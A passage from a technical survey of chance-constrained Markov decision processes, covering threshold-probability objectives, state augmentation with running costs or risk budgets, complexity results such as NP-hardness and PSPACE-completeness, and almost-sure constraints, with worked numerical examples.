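A policy can also track how much of the target remains. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) add a "remaining goal" to the state, which starts at the target and falls by each reward the planner collects. This carries the same information as the running total, but changing the target changes only the starting value. A backward recursion that covers all starting values therefore solves the problem for every target at once.

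Xia and Pan use this to find the best target for a fixed probability. The value-at-risk of a policy at level α is the smallest number λ for which the total is at most λ with probability at least α, and they look for the policy that maximizes it. Their algorithm takes the value-at-risk of the current policy as a target and finds the policy with the smallest probability of ending at or below it. If that probability is less than α, the new policy has a higher value-at-risk, and the algorithm repeats the step from the new policy. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

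In the example with s₀ and s₁, let α = 0.3. Always choosing a has a value-at-risk of −1, since half the runs end at −1. Choosing a after +1 and b after −1 reduces the probability of ending at −1 or below to 0.25, the smallest achievable. This is less than 0.3, so the algorithm switches to this policy, whose value-at-risk is 0. Every policy ends at 0 or below with probability at least 0.5, so the search stops there.

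### When randomization helps

A planner who only maximizes the probability of reaching a target gains nothing by randomizing. Xu and Mannor prove this for policies that use the whole history, policies that use the running total, and Markov policies. A randomized policy is equivalent to a mixed policy, which picks a deterministic policy at random at the start. Its probability of success is therefore a weighted average of the deterministic policies' probabilities, and at least one of those policies does no worse than the average.

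This argument doesn't apply to maximizing expected reward under a bound on the failure probability, because the policies on the list with the highest expected reward may exceed the bound. Suppose the planner in the example maximizes the expected total and must reach 0 with probability at least 0.6. The only deterministic policy that meets this requirement chooses a after +1 and b after −1, for an expected total of −0.25. It succeeds more often than necessary. A better policy still chooses a after +1 but chooses b after −1 only with probability 0.4. It reaches the target with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.6 and has an expected total of −0.1.

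### The linear program on pairs

Xu and Mannor solve the constrained problem by linear programming. Let x_t(s, C, a) be the probability that at time t the run is in state s with total C and the policy takes action a, and let z(s, C) be the probability that the run ends in state s with total C. The planner maximizes the expected total,

Σ C · z(s, C), summed over all pairs,

subject to

Σ z(s, C) ≥ 1 − δ, summed over the pairs with C ≥ V.

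The other conditions are the same as in the program for the failure flag, with the running total replacing the flag. Another set of equations sets each z(s, C) equal to the probability of arriving at the pair (s, C) in the last step. As before, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one combination of state, total and time.

In the example, the solution has x₁(s₁, +1, a) = 0.5, x₁(s₁, −1, a) = 0.3 and x₁(s₁, −1, b) = 0.2. These values determine the policy's action probabilities. The probability that a run is at s₁ with total −1 is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the policy chooses b there with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

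### How the number of pairs grows

If every reward is a whole number between −K and K, the total after T steps lies between −TK and TK, so it has 2TK + 1 possible values. The table gives the numbers for 100 original states and 20 steps.

| Largest reward K | Possible totals | Pairs of state and total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 401 | 40,100 |
| 1,000 | 40,001 | 4,000,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000,001 | 4,000,000,100 |

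With five actions, the linear program has about 4 million unknowns x for K = 10 and 400 million for K = 1,000. The program with a failure flag would have at most 20,000 unknowns.

The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps and in K itself. The algorithm is therefore pseudo-polynomial, because raising K from 10 to 1,000 adds only two digits to the input but multiplies the number of pairs by about 100. The knapsack table grows with the capacity in the same way. No algorithm is likely to remove this dependence entirely, because the problem is NP-hard.

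The important quantity is the number of different totals the policy has to distinguish. If all rewards up to 1,000 are multiples of 100, the planner can divide them by 100 and return to 401 totals. When costs are never negative and the objective is a separate reward, all totals above the limit B can share a single value, since no later cost can bring the run back within the limit. With whole-number costs from 0 to 10 over 20 steps, this leaves 52 values instead of 201 when B = 50, and only the two values of the failure flag when B = 0.

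Xu and Mannor tried the method on a machine that wears out through four states and can be replaced at a random cost of at most 5. Over 20 steps, this gives at most 404 pairs of state and running cost. They computed one policy for each cost target from 5 to 9, plus the policy that minimizes expected cost, and simulated each policy 1,000 times. In the simulations, each policy with a target had the best chance of meeting that target.

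### Discounted costs

Discounting can greatly increase the number of possible totals, even when the rewards are small whole numbers. If a run earns 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps, the undiscounted total has 21 possible values. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, no two sequences of rewards give the same total, so there are 2^20 (about a million) possible values. Xia and Pan note that, in general, the number of possible totals grows exponentially with the horizon.

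The remaining allowance is easier to work with than the running cost here, because the planner can rescale it at every step. Let b be the limit on the discounted cost from now on. If the next step costs c, the whole discounted cost stays within b exactly when

c + γ · (discounted cost after this step) ≤ b,

so the new allowance is

b′ = (b − c)/γ.

*Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Toyonaga and Nakao, 2000) uses this rule for rewards. With γ = 0.9 and an allowance of b = 5, a cost of 0.5 leaves the allowance at 5, a cost of 1 lowers it to 4.44, and a cost of 0 raises it to 5.56. The allowance can rise because later costs are discounted more.

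Over an infinite horizon, this rescaling removes time from the problem. The remaining problem from state s with allowance b is the same at step 3 as at step 300, so a policy can base its action on s and b alone. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a run with a negative allowance has already failed, and one with an allowance of 10 or more cannot fail, since a cost of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 10. The planner therefore needs to consider only allowances between 0 and 10, but a great many different values can occur in that range.

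Toyonaga and Nakao computed the smallest probability that the discounted reward stays at or below a given level, as a function of that level, and counted the jumps in their approximations. They ran the recursion twice, assuming first that the planner earns nothing after the last computed step and then that it earns the largest possible reward at every later step. The true probability lies between the two results. In a model with three states and three actions, the two results for one starting state were within 0.003 of each other after eight rounds, but each approximation already had 10,857 jumps. The discount factor was only 0.05, so each step counted for a twentieth of the one before. They reported that ten rounds often took around a dozen hours even with fewer than ten states and actions.

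### Rounding the rewards

Rounding limits the number of possible totals when rewards are discounted or are not whole numbers. Xu and Mannor round every reward down to a multiple of a small step h and solve the rounded problem exactly. Over T steps, the rounded total is never above the true total and at most Th below it. So the true total reaches V whenever the rounded total does, and the rounded total is sure to reach V if the true total reaches V + Th.

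Setting h = ε/T gives their Theorem 4. If π̂ is the optimal policy for the rounded problem, then every policy π satisfies

P(total under π ≥ V + ε) ≤ P(total under π̂ ≥ V).

The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, in K and in 1/ε. With 100 states, 20 steps, rewards between −10 and 10 and ε = 1, the rounding step is 0.05, which gives 8,001 totals and 800,100 state-total pairs. For discounted runs that never end, the planner can stop the calculation once the remaining rewards are too small to matter.

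The theorem compares π̂ with what other policies achieve for a slightly higher target. For the original target, π̂ can do much worse than the best policy. Suppose there is one step, the target is 0.99 and h = 0.05. One action always earns 0.99, while another earns 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Rounding reduces the first action's reward to 0.95, which is below the target, so the planner chooses the second action. This succeeds with probability 0.1, although the first action would always have succeeded. The theorem still holds because the first action never reaches 0.99 + 0.05.

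Rounding rewards down, or costs up, is cautious under a chance constraint, because any policy that satisfies the constraint after rounding also satisfies the original one. But the rounded problem may have no admissible policy even when the original does. If the planner in this example must reach the target with probability at least 0.5, the safe action is admissible before rounding, but neither action is admissible afterward. Lowering the target in the rounded problem by ε avoids this, but a run that counts as a success may then miss the original target by up to ε. Xu and Mannor say that rounding also works for the constrained problem but state no separate theorem for it.

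### Earlier work on threshold probabilities

There was already a substantial literature on maximizing the probability of meeting a target in finite-horizon and discounted MDPs, mostly under the name "threshold probability". Xu and Mannor stated that they knew of no earlier work on this problem or on using that probability as a constraint. In *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (1993), White, who had earlier placed limits on the probabilities of entering specific states, derived an optimality equation and gave algorithms for solving it. Bouakiz and Kebir studied the recursion for both finite and infinite horizons in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision processes* (1995).

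White argued that an optimal stationary policy exists for the infinite-horizon problem, but Wu and Lin pointed out in 1999 that one of the lemmas in White's paper was wrong. Ohtsubo and Toyonaga (2002), in *Optimal policy for minimizing risk models in Markov decision processes*, gave a condition under which the lemma holds and an optimal policy exists. *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, by Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, reports that Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) had proposed maximizing the probability that total cost stays within a threshold.

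*Risk Minimizing Strategies for Revenue Management Problems with Target Values* (Koenig and Meissner, 2009) also appeared before Xu and Mannor's paper. It studies a finite-horizon problem in which an airline accepts or rejects booking requests before a flight and wants to reach a revenue target. Following Wu and Lin, it includes the revenue still needed in the state and works backwards from departure.

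In one of their examples, an airline has one seat left. In the last period, a request arrives at a fare of 200 with probability 0.1 and at a fare of 100 with probability 0.15. Suppose a customer offers 100 one period earlier. Waiting earns only 0.1 · 200 + 0.15 · 100 = 35 on average, so an airline that maximizes expected revenue accepts. But an airline that still needs 200 to reach its revenue target should refuse, because selling the seat for 100 would end its only chance of doing so.

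Koenig and Meissner point out that once a run has reached its target, every action gives the same probability of success. They suggest maximizing expected revenue from then on. Actions are also tied when the target is out of reach, since every policy then has zero probability of success.

The constrained version also had a predecessor, a 2008 pricing model by Levin and colleagues. As Koenig and Meissner describe it, the model maximizes expected revenue while requiring a minimum revenue with a given probability, and it adds the revenue earned so far to the state. So remembering the running total was established before 2011, for targets in general and for chance constraints in at least one application. Xu and Mannor's more distinctive contribution concerns computation. They treated general finite-horizon MDPs, showed how the amount of computation grows with the size of the rewards, bounded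 the rounding error, and proved the problem NP-hard.

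## Why cost limits make planning hard

The linear program on pairs of state and running cost can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the costs. No other method can always solve the problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, because planning under a cost limit is NP-hard even when policies can be randomized and depend on the whole history.

### A knapsack with fixed costs

A single-state process that encodes the knapsack problem is enough to show that cost limits make planning hard. At step i, the planner may take or leave item i. Taking it gives a reward v_i at a cost w_i, while leaving it has zero reward and cost. The cost limit B is the capacity of the knapsack, and the total cost may exceed B with probability at most δ. Only the planner's choices can be random.

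The best value follows from a short derivation. Under any policy, each run ends with some set of items. If the set fits within B, it is worth at most OPT, the value of the best set that fits. If it doesn't fit, it is worth at most V_all, the value of all the items together. At most a fraction δ of runs may exceed the limit, so if the items don't all fit,

best expected reward = (1 − δ) · OPT + δ · V_all.

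The planner achieves this with one random draw before the run starts, taking everything with probability δ and the best set that fits otherwise.

In the earlier example, the items have values 6, 10 and 12 and weights 1, 2 and 3, and the capacity is 5. The best set that fits contains the second and third items and has a total value of 22, while all three items have a total value of 28. With δ = 0.1, the best expected reward is therefore 0.9 · 22 + 0.1 · 28 = 22.6. One optimal policy always takes the second and third items and takes the first with probability 0.1.

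Subtracting δ · V_all from the best expected reward and dividing by 1 − δ gives OPT, the optimal value of the knapsack problem. An algorithm that computed the best expected reward would therefore also solve the knapsack problem, so the planning problem is NP-hard for every fixed δ below 1.

Randomization made the two-step problem with a forbidden set easy because that constraint limits the total risk over all runs. A cost limit applies to each run separately, so the third item's full weight counts in every run that takes it. Limiting the expected weight to 5 would allow the fractional solution worth 24, but two thirds of the runs would then weigh 6.

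### When even an admissible policy is hard to find

In this construction, the planner can always satisfy the constraint by taking no items, so only the best policy is hard to find. Xu and Mannor's reduction shows that deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraint can also be hard. Their problem has no separate cost and requires the total reward to reach a target V with probability at least α, so the reduction has to encode the items' weights in the transition probabilities.

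The states s₁, …, s_n form a chain with one item at each state. Skipping item i earns nothing and always leads to the next state. Taking it earns v_i but leads to the next state only with probability 2^(−w_i). Otherwise the run enters a bad state and loses so much that it can no longer reach the target V. A policy that takes items with total weight w therefore avoids the bad state with probability 2^(−w). If the capacity is W and α = 2^(−W), a policy reaches V with probability at least α exactly when its items are worth at least V and weigh at most W.

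For the three items, W = 5 and α = 1/32. Suppose the target is 22.

| Items taken | Value | Weight | Probability of surviving | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 18 | 4 | 1/16 | No, value too low |
| Second and third | 22 | 5 | 1/32 | Yes |
| All three | 28 | 6 | 1/64 | No, survival too unlikely |

With a target of 23, no policy would satisfy the constraint.

Memory doesn't help, because a run still on the chain has survived every risk so far, and its earlier rewards depend only on the planner's choices. Randomization doesn't help either, because it never raises the maximum probability of reaching a target. Xu and Mannor therefore state the result for six classes of policies, from deterministic Markov policies to randomized policies that use the whole history.

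The example allows 31 runs out of 32 to fail, which no real planner would accept, but the problem is just as hard with a realistic bound. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, change the required probability to 1/2 by adding a first step that ends some runs immediately. Here, this step succeeds immediately with probability 15/31 and otherwise starts the original run. A policy that succeeded with probability 1/32 now succeeds with probability 15/31 + (16/31) · (1/32) = 1/2. Raising the probability of immediate success to 0.897 lowers the allowed failure probability to δ = 0.1.

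The problem is hard because each successful run must collect items worth at least V. If the planner instead maximized the expected value of the items and only had to limit the probability of entering the bad state, linear programming would solve it.

### The digits in the reduction

A proof of NP-hardness must turn a knapsack problem into a planning problem in polynomial time, and this reduction can take longer. The probability 2^(−w) takes w digits to write as a binary fraction. A weight of 10^30 has only 31 decimal digits, but its probability has 10^30 binary digits. The reduction is fast only if the weights are small, and the knapsack table already solves those problems quickly.

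Xu and Mannor don't count these digits in their proof. The proof is valid if the input may contain powers in the short form 2^(−w), but it doesn't establish hardness for probabilities written as ordinary fractions. A small change fixes this. Let N be the sum of the weights, which are whole numbers, and assume that W is less than N, since otherwise all the items fit.

1. Replace the survival probability 2^(−w_i) with 2^(−w_i/N), which is at least 1/2. A set with total weight w then survives with probability 2^(−w/N).
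2. Compare the heaviest set that could fit, with weight W, and the lightest that could not, with weight W + 1. Their survival probabilities differ by at least 1/(4N).
3. Round each survival probability with an error of at most 1/(16nN). A set has at most n items, so this changes its survival probability by at most 1/(16N).
4. Choose α halfway between the exact survival probabilities for weights W and W + 1, and round it with an error below 1/(16N).

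The two rounding errors together are less than 1/(8N), so a set's survival probability is at least α if and only if the set fits. The probabilities need only slightly more digits than N. For 100 items with weights of up to 30 digits, 36 decimal places are enough.

In the example, N = 6 and two decimal places suffice. The survival probabilities are 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. The second and third items together have a survival probability of 0.79 · 0.71 = 0.561, and all three have one of 0.499. With α = 0.53, the planner can reach a target of 22 but not one of 23, as before.

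The repaired reduction is consistent with Xu and Mannor's pseudo-polynomial algorithm. The running total is now the value of the items taken, so their algorithm is fast if the values are small. A knapsack problem with small values is also easy, because a table can list the smallest weight for each total value. The hard instances must therefore have values with many digits.

### Checking a single policy

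Computing the risk of even one fixed policy is hard under a cost limit with random costs. It is easier under a failure-state constraint, where a backward recursion computes the risk of a given Markov policy, with the failure flag added to the state if necessary. Checking a solution to a knapsack problem is also easy, since a planner only has to add up the weights.

Suppose there are no choices, and each of n steps costs w_i with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Every subset of the weights is equally likely, so

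P(total ≤ B) = (number of subsets with sum at most B) / 2^n.

For weights 1, 2 and 3 and B = 3, five of the eight subsets have a total of at most B, so the probability is 5/8. Checking whether P(total ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ therefore means checking whether at least a fraction 1 − δ of the subsets have a total of at most B.

*The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* (Haase and Kiefer, 2015) proves that deciding whether at least K subsets have a sum of at most B is PP-complete. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomized polynomial-time algorithm outputs "yes" with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the answer is "yes". This probability may be so close to 1/2 that running the algorithm many times doesn't reveal the answer. A PP-complete problem is in PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in PP.

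Their proof counts the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. Earlier work had shown how to turn a formula into a list of numbers and a target t so that the number of satisfying assignments equals the number of subsets whose sum is exactly t. That number is the difference between two counts:

(subsets with sum at most t) − (subsets with sum at most t − 1).

If we had an algorithm that decides whether a count is at least K, we could find both counts by binary search. For the weights 1, 2 and 3 and t = 3, the counts are 5 and 3. They differ by 2 because two subsets, {3} and {1, 2}, sum to exactly 3.

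PP contains NP and is probably much larger. Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm that can call a solver for PP can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy's classes begin with P and NP and continue with problems whose definitions alternate "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. If counting subsets were in NP, the hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

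The same paper applies the result to a path through a network whose links have independent random delays. It is PP-complete to decide whether the total delay stays within a limit with at least a given probability. So even after a driver has chosen every road to the airport, computing the exact chance of arriving on time is still hard.

In practice, about 18,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate any policy's failure probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the costs. The theorem concerns cases in which a single subset out of 2^n decides whether the probability is above the threshold, and few planners know their model well enough for such a difference to matter. But simulation only evaluates a given policy. In the knapsack with fixed costs, checking a policy is trivial, and the hard part is choosing among exponentially many sets.

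### Choices and chance together

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* studies whether some policy can keep the total cost within a budget B with at least a given probability. Haase and Kiefer assume that costs are nonnegative whole numbers and that every policy eventually reaches a final state with probability 1. They also allow combinations of limits, such as a total between 10 and 20.

The 2014 results distinguish processes that can return to a state from those that cannot. The second kind includes every finite-horizon MDP, since the planner can treat each combination of state and time as a separate state. The table lists these results.

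| Process | One limit on the total cost | Combination of limits |
|---|---|---|
| No choices, no returns | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| No choices, returns possible | PP-hard, in PSPACE | PP-hard and PosSLP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Choices, no returns | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Choices, returns possible | PSPACE-hard, in EXP | EXP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and PP. EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length. Some problems in EXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the EXP-complete case is intractable even if P = NP.

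For a finite horizon, the problem is in PSPACE because a recursive search can solve it using polynomial memory. Given a state and the cost so far, the search computes the highest probability of success by trying each action and each possible outcome. It stores only the branch it is exploring and recomputes everything else when needed. This can take exponential time, but the search is never deeper than the number of states.

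To prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, Haase and Kiefer start from a game in which two players take turns accepting or rejecting numbers from a list. The first player wants the accepted numbers to add up to t, and deciding whether she can force this is PSPACE-complete. If a coin replaces the second player, the first player can win with probability 1 exactly when she can force a win in the original game, because the coin can produce any sequence of opposing moves.

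This directly proves hardness for the requirement that the total cost equal t. A limit of the form "total at most B" needs another idea, because a planner who only wants to keep costs down would never accept a number. The construction therefore gives the planner a reason to incur costs. Each time the run incurs a cost k, it ends immediately with a small probability k/M, and this counts as a success if the total is still at most B. A run that never ends early incurs a final cost that exceeds the limit. The probability of success is therefore roughly the total before this final cost divided by M, as long as that total is at most B, so the planner does best by getting as close to B as possible without exceeding it. With suitable numbers, the planner can reach the required probability only by making this total exactly B for every sequence of coin tosses, which is possible only if the first player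 can always win the game.

This result also suggests that optimal policies sometimes need memory. If the best action always depended only on the state, an algorithm could guess an action for each state and use a PP solver to check the resulting policy. PSPACE would then be no larger than the class of problems solvable in this way, which Haase and Kiefer consider unlikely. Likewise, if some optimal policy always had a short description, such as a small program that takes the state and the running cost and returns an action, an algorithm could guess and check that program. So under the usual assumptions, some problems have no optimal policy with a short description. Under a failure-state constraint, by contrast, an optimal policy needs only a list with one entry for each combination of state, flag and time.

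When a process can return to a state, its runs can be exponentially longer than its description. For processes without choices, Haase and Kiefer show that deciding whether the total cost satisfies a combination of limits with a given probability is at least as hard as PosSLP. This is the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, produces a positive number. PosSLP is difficult because repeated squaring produces numbers too long to write out after a few dozen steps.

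When the process involves choices, deciding whether a combination of cost limits can be met with the required probability is EXP-complete, but Haase and Kiefer left open the exact complexity for a single limit. Their proof for a finite horizon doesn't carry over, because runs of exponential length can have probabilities so small that writing the required threshold would take exponentially many digits.

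A planner may instead want the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer show that finding it is as hard as checking a single budget, because binary search can find it by checking one budget at a time. They give a starting budget that is always large enough. For a process with three states, a largest cost of 10, a smallest positive transition probability of 0.5 and a required probability of 0.9, that starting budget is 590, so ten checks are enough.

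### No failures allowed

Planning under a cost limit remains hard when δ = 0, even though the constraint then depends only on which costs can occur, not on how likely they are. The planner still needs to track the running cost. Under a failure-state constraint, setting δ = 0 removes the need for the failure flag.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running cost to stay within B at every step with probability 1. This is the earlier anytime constraint with δ = 0. When costs cannot be negative, it is the same as the ordinary cost limit.

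A simple example with one state and two steps shows how much reward a Markov policy can lose. The first step costs B or 0 with equal probability, whatever the planner does. At the second step, one action has a reward of x and a cost of B, while the other has neither. A policy that remembers the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, and earns x/2 on average. A Markov policy can't use the first cost, so if it takes the reward with any positive probability, it will sometimes incur a total cost of 2B, which the limit forbids. It must therefore always decline the reward, and earns 0. Since x can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

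Randomization no longer helps when δ = 0. McMahan and Zhu prove this by replacing each random choice with the highest-value action it could select. Every run possible under the new policy was already possible under the old one, so the largest possible cost doesn't rise. The expected reward doesn't fall, because each replacement has the highest value among the possible actions. In the three-item example, the best value with δ = 0 is 22, and the extra 0.6 with δ = 0.1 comes entirely from runs that exceed the limit.

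The optimal value can also change abruptly. Suppose one action has reward x and costs exactly B. If its cost rises at all, the planner can no longer take it and the value falls from x to 0. McMahan and Zhu conclude that linear programming and similar methods cannot solve the problem directly, because the optimal value is not a continuous function of the costs.

Such jumps also occur when δ is positive. If the third item in the example weighs 3.001 instead of 3, it no longer fits with the second. The best set is then worth 18, and with δ = 0.1 the best expected reward falls from 22.6 to 0.9 · 18 + 0.1 · 28 = 19. With a limit of 5 on the expected weight, the same change lowers the best expected reward only from 24 to about 23.997. Under a cost limit, a small error can make a policy inadmissible, so a planner who estimates costs from data needs a safety margin.

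McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and fixed costs and rewards. They use the knapsack construction with fixed costs described above, with δ = 0. The problem is in NP because a plan is a list of actions, and we can check it by adding up its costs and rewards.

If costs are random, the problem is probably no longer in NP. Suppose each of the weights 1, 2 and 3 is added to the cost with probability 1/2, and the limit is 6. At the end, the planner may collect a reward of 1 at a cost of 3. This stays within the limit only if the weights already added sum to at most 3. That holds for 5 of the 8 equally likely subsets, so the best expected reward is 5/8. Computing the best value therefore means counting subsets. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013) uses a similar construction for planning with both a worst-case guarantee and a good average,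 and concludes that this problem is probably outside NP.

With two cost limits, even finding an admissible policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the planner must add the next number to either the first or the second cost, and neither cost may exceed half the sum of all the numbers. An admissible policy therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For 1, 2 and 3, both limits are 3, and the planner can meet them by adding 1 and 2 to one cost and 3 to the other.

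### The smallest safe budget

Deciding whether an admissible policy exists is easy with a single limit and δ = 0. The planner works backwards and computes the smallest budget that is certain to suffice from each state, using the worst possible outcome of each action instead of the average. If the budget needed at the start is at most B, an admissible policy exists. This works because the probabilities of the outcomes don't matter. Finding an admissible policy is NP-hard in Xu and Mannor's problem, where those probabilities affect whether a policy is admissible.

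Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use such a recursion for a simple kind of cost. Each step causes either no damage or one unit of damage, and a run may suffer at most Δ units with probability 1. Let k(s, a) be the smallest damage budget that makes action a safe in state s, provided that the planner acts as cautiously as possible afterwards. Then

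k(s, a) = max over s′ of [ damage possible on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where s′ ranges over the states that can follow, and the first term is 1 if damage can occur on that transition and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with k = 0 everywhere and applies the rule until nothing changes. An action is safe exactly when the remaining damage budget is at least k(s, a).

In one example, a state has two actions and the damage budget is Δ. Going left gives a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and returns to the same state. Going right ends the run. Going left needs a budget of k = 1, while going right needs none (k = 0). The optimal policy goes left Δ times and then right, for a reward of Δ. A stationary policy's choice depends only on the current state, not on how many times it has already gone left. If it goes left with any positive probability, it might do so more than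 Δ times, so it must always go right, for a reward of 0. A policy based on both the state and the remaining budget can be stationary and optimal.

Castellano and colleagues compare this policy with one that only limits the expected damage. If the expected damage may be at most 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage exceeds 5 units in about a third of runs, because the probability of going left six times in a row is (5/6)^6 = 0.335. With Δ = 5, the policy that tracks its budget causes exactly 5 units of damage in every run and earns the same average reward.

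The smallest safe budget is also comparatively easy to learn, because the learner only needs to discover which transitions can occur, without estimating their probabilities accurately. If there are 100 states and 5 actions, and every possible transition has probability at least 0.05, their bound implies that 323 samples of each action in each state will reveal all possible transitions with probability at least 0.99.

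*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, treats the case in which no damage is acceptable. A single damaging outcome is then enough to rule out an action, but the learner has to suffer that damage to find out. In the simplest version, the learner repeatedly chooses among machines, and needs 20 tries on average to discover that a machine is unsafe if it causes damage 5% of the time.

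### When costs have few digits

With unit damage, where every cost is 0 or 1, the remaining budget takes only Δ + 1 values, so the augmented problem is small unless Δ is very large. A budget of 1, for example, only doubles the number of states. When costs can be fractions, the problem is NP-hard even with a budget of 1, because dividing all weights by the capacity turns any knapsack problem into one with capacity 1. McMahan and Zhu cite this hardness to object that knowing the smallest safe budget need not lead to an efficient solution, but it does not apply to unit damage.

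For general costs, McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm first works forwards, listing every pair of state and running cost reachable using only actions that cannot exceed the limit at that step. Some of these pairs are dead ends, where every available action might exceed the limit. The algorithm then runs Bellman's recursion backwards over the list and gives the dead ends a value of minus infinity, so that the optimal policy avoids them.

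The running time depends on the number of different running costs that can occur at any one step. If every cost has at most k binary digits, a run has T steps and there are d cost limits, this number is at most

T^d · 2^((k+1)d).

With eight binary digits, 20 steps and one limit, the bound is 10,240 running costs. Each extra digit doubles the bound, while adding a second limit instead raises it to about 105 million. For a fixed number of limits, the algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time if the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

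McMahan and Zhu note that computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so their algorithm is technically efficient on any real machine. But with 64 digits, the bound for 20 steps is about 7 · 10^20 running costs. In their test with 15 items and random costs between 0 and 1, the exact algorithm took about a minute because almost every one of the 32,768 possible sets had a different total. The limit was 15, which the items could never exceed, so the best policy was to take everything, and the running costs that the algorithm spent its time listing made no difference to the decision.

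## The remaining risk budget as part of the state

The failure flag and the running cost record what has already happened, and anyone with a log of the run can compute them without knowing the policy. A remaining risk budget, by contrast, is the largest execution risk that the policy still allows from the present point on. At each step, the policy sets how much of this budget each possible next state may use.

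The limit of δ/q at state z in the earlier example was a budget of this kind, and it was easy to find because the other branch needed no risk. When several branches need risk, the planner can add the budget to the state, compute the best reward for every possible budget, and then decide how to divide the risk among the branches.

### How a budget passes to the next states

Suppose a run that has not failed is in state s with budget b, and the chosen action leads into the forbidden set F with probability r. (On its own, r is a probability here. The reward is always written r(s, a).) Runs that fail at this step have an execution risk of 1, and the others have the risk of the state they reach, so

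execution risk = r + (1 − r) · (average risk of the next states if this step does not fail).

This stays within b exactly when the average is at most

(b − r)/(1 − r).

With b = 0.1 and r = 0.04, the next states may have an average budget of (0.1 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.0625. Subtracting without dividing gives 0.06, which is stricter than necessary because only 96% of runs remain. A later risk of 0.06 would bring the total to 0.04 + 0.96 · 0.06 = 0.0976, which is below the allowed 0.1.

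The choice of update rule can determine whether a planner accepts a plan. Suppose each of three steps fails with probability 0.034. The total risk is 1 − 0.966³ = 0.0986, so the plan satisfies δ = 0.1. Under the correct rule, the budget falls from 0.1 to 0.0683 and then to 0.0355, which is enough for the third step. With subtraction, it falls to 0.066 and then to 0.032, which is less than 0.034, so the planner wrongly rejects the plan.

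The rule restricts only the average, so the policy can divide the budget unevenly between next states. If two next states are equally likely and the average can be at most 0.0625, one can receive 0.125 and the other 0.

There is also a form of the rule without the division. Let β(s′) be the budget for next state s′, and give every forbidden state a budget of 1, since failure is certain there. The condition is then

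Σ p(s′ | s, a) · β(s′) ≤ b.

In the example, 0.04 · 1 + 0.96 · 0.0625 = 0.1. A budget of 1 also removes the constraint from the rest of the run, so after a failure the policy can keep the budget at 1 and maximize reward alone. The state therefore doesn't need a separate failure flag.

### A cap on every path

A simpler rule is to require the step risks along every possible run to add up to at most δ. This keeps the probability of failure at or below δ, because that probability is the average, over all runs, of the total step risk a run faces up to its first failure.

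The cap is not necessary, however. Part of the loss comes from adding risks without dividing by the probability of survival, as with Boole's inequality, but the larger part can come from treating every path alike. In the example with z and q = 0.4, the cap halves the reward, just as imposing δ at z did. With budgets, the policy can assign 0.25 to z and nothing to the safe branch at the start, so it can always take the risky action at z.

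### Bellman's equation on states and budgets

Let W(t, s, b) be the largest expected reward that the planner can still collect from state s at time t if the execution risk may be at most b. At the end, W(T, s, b) = 0 for every allowed state. Before that,

W(t, s, b) = max over a and β of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · W(t+1, s′, β(s′)) ],

where the budgets β(s′) lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the condition above. A forbidden state with a budget below 1 has the value minus infinity, so the planner never chooses it. A planner who may randomize can draw the action and the budgets together, as long as the budgets average at most b over the draw as well.

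For example, the rover from the first section might have two actions left. On the rim, drilling earns 5 and requires a risk budget of 0.1, while taking photographs earns 3 and requires none. Climbing reaches the rim with probability 0.8, so climbing and then drilling requires a budget of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 at the start, while surveying twice requires none.

| Budget at the start | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 or more |
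|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Best randomized policy | 4 | 4.1 | 4.25 | 4.4 |

With δ = 0.05, the best randomized policy climbs with probability 0.625 and a budget of 0.08. Otherwise it surveys twice with a budget of 0. Weighted by their probabilities, the two budgets average 0.05. If the rover always climbed and randomized only on the rim, its budget there would be 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, enough to drill 62.5% of the time. This would earn 3.8, less than surveying. The planner therefore has to draw the action and its budget together.

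### Why the equation is correct

The proof is by backward induction. At time T, no reward is left to earn and an allowed state carries no further risk, so W is correct. Suppose W is correct at time t + 1.

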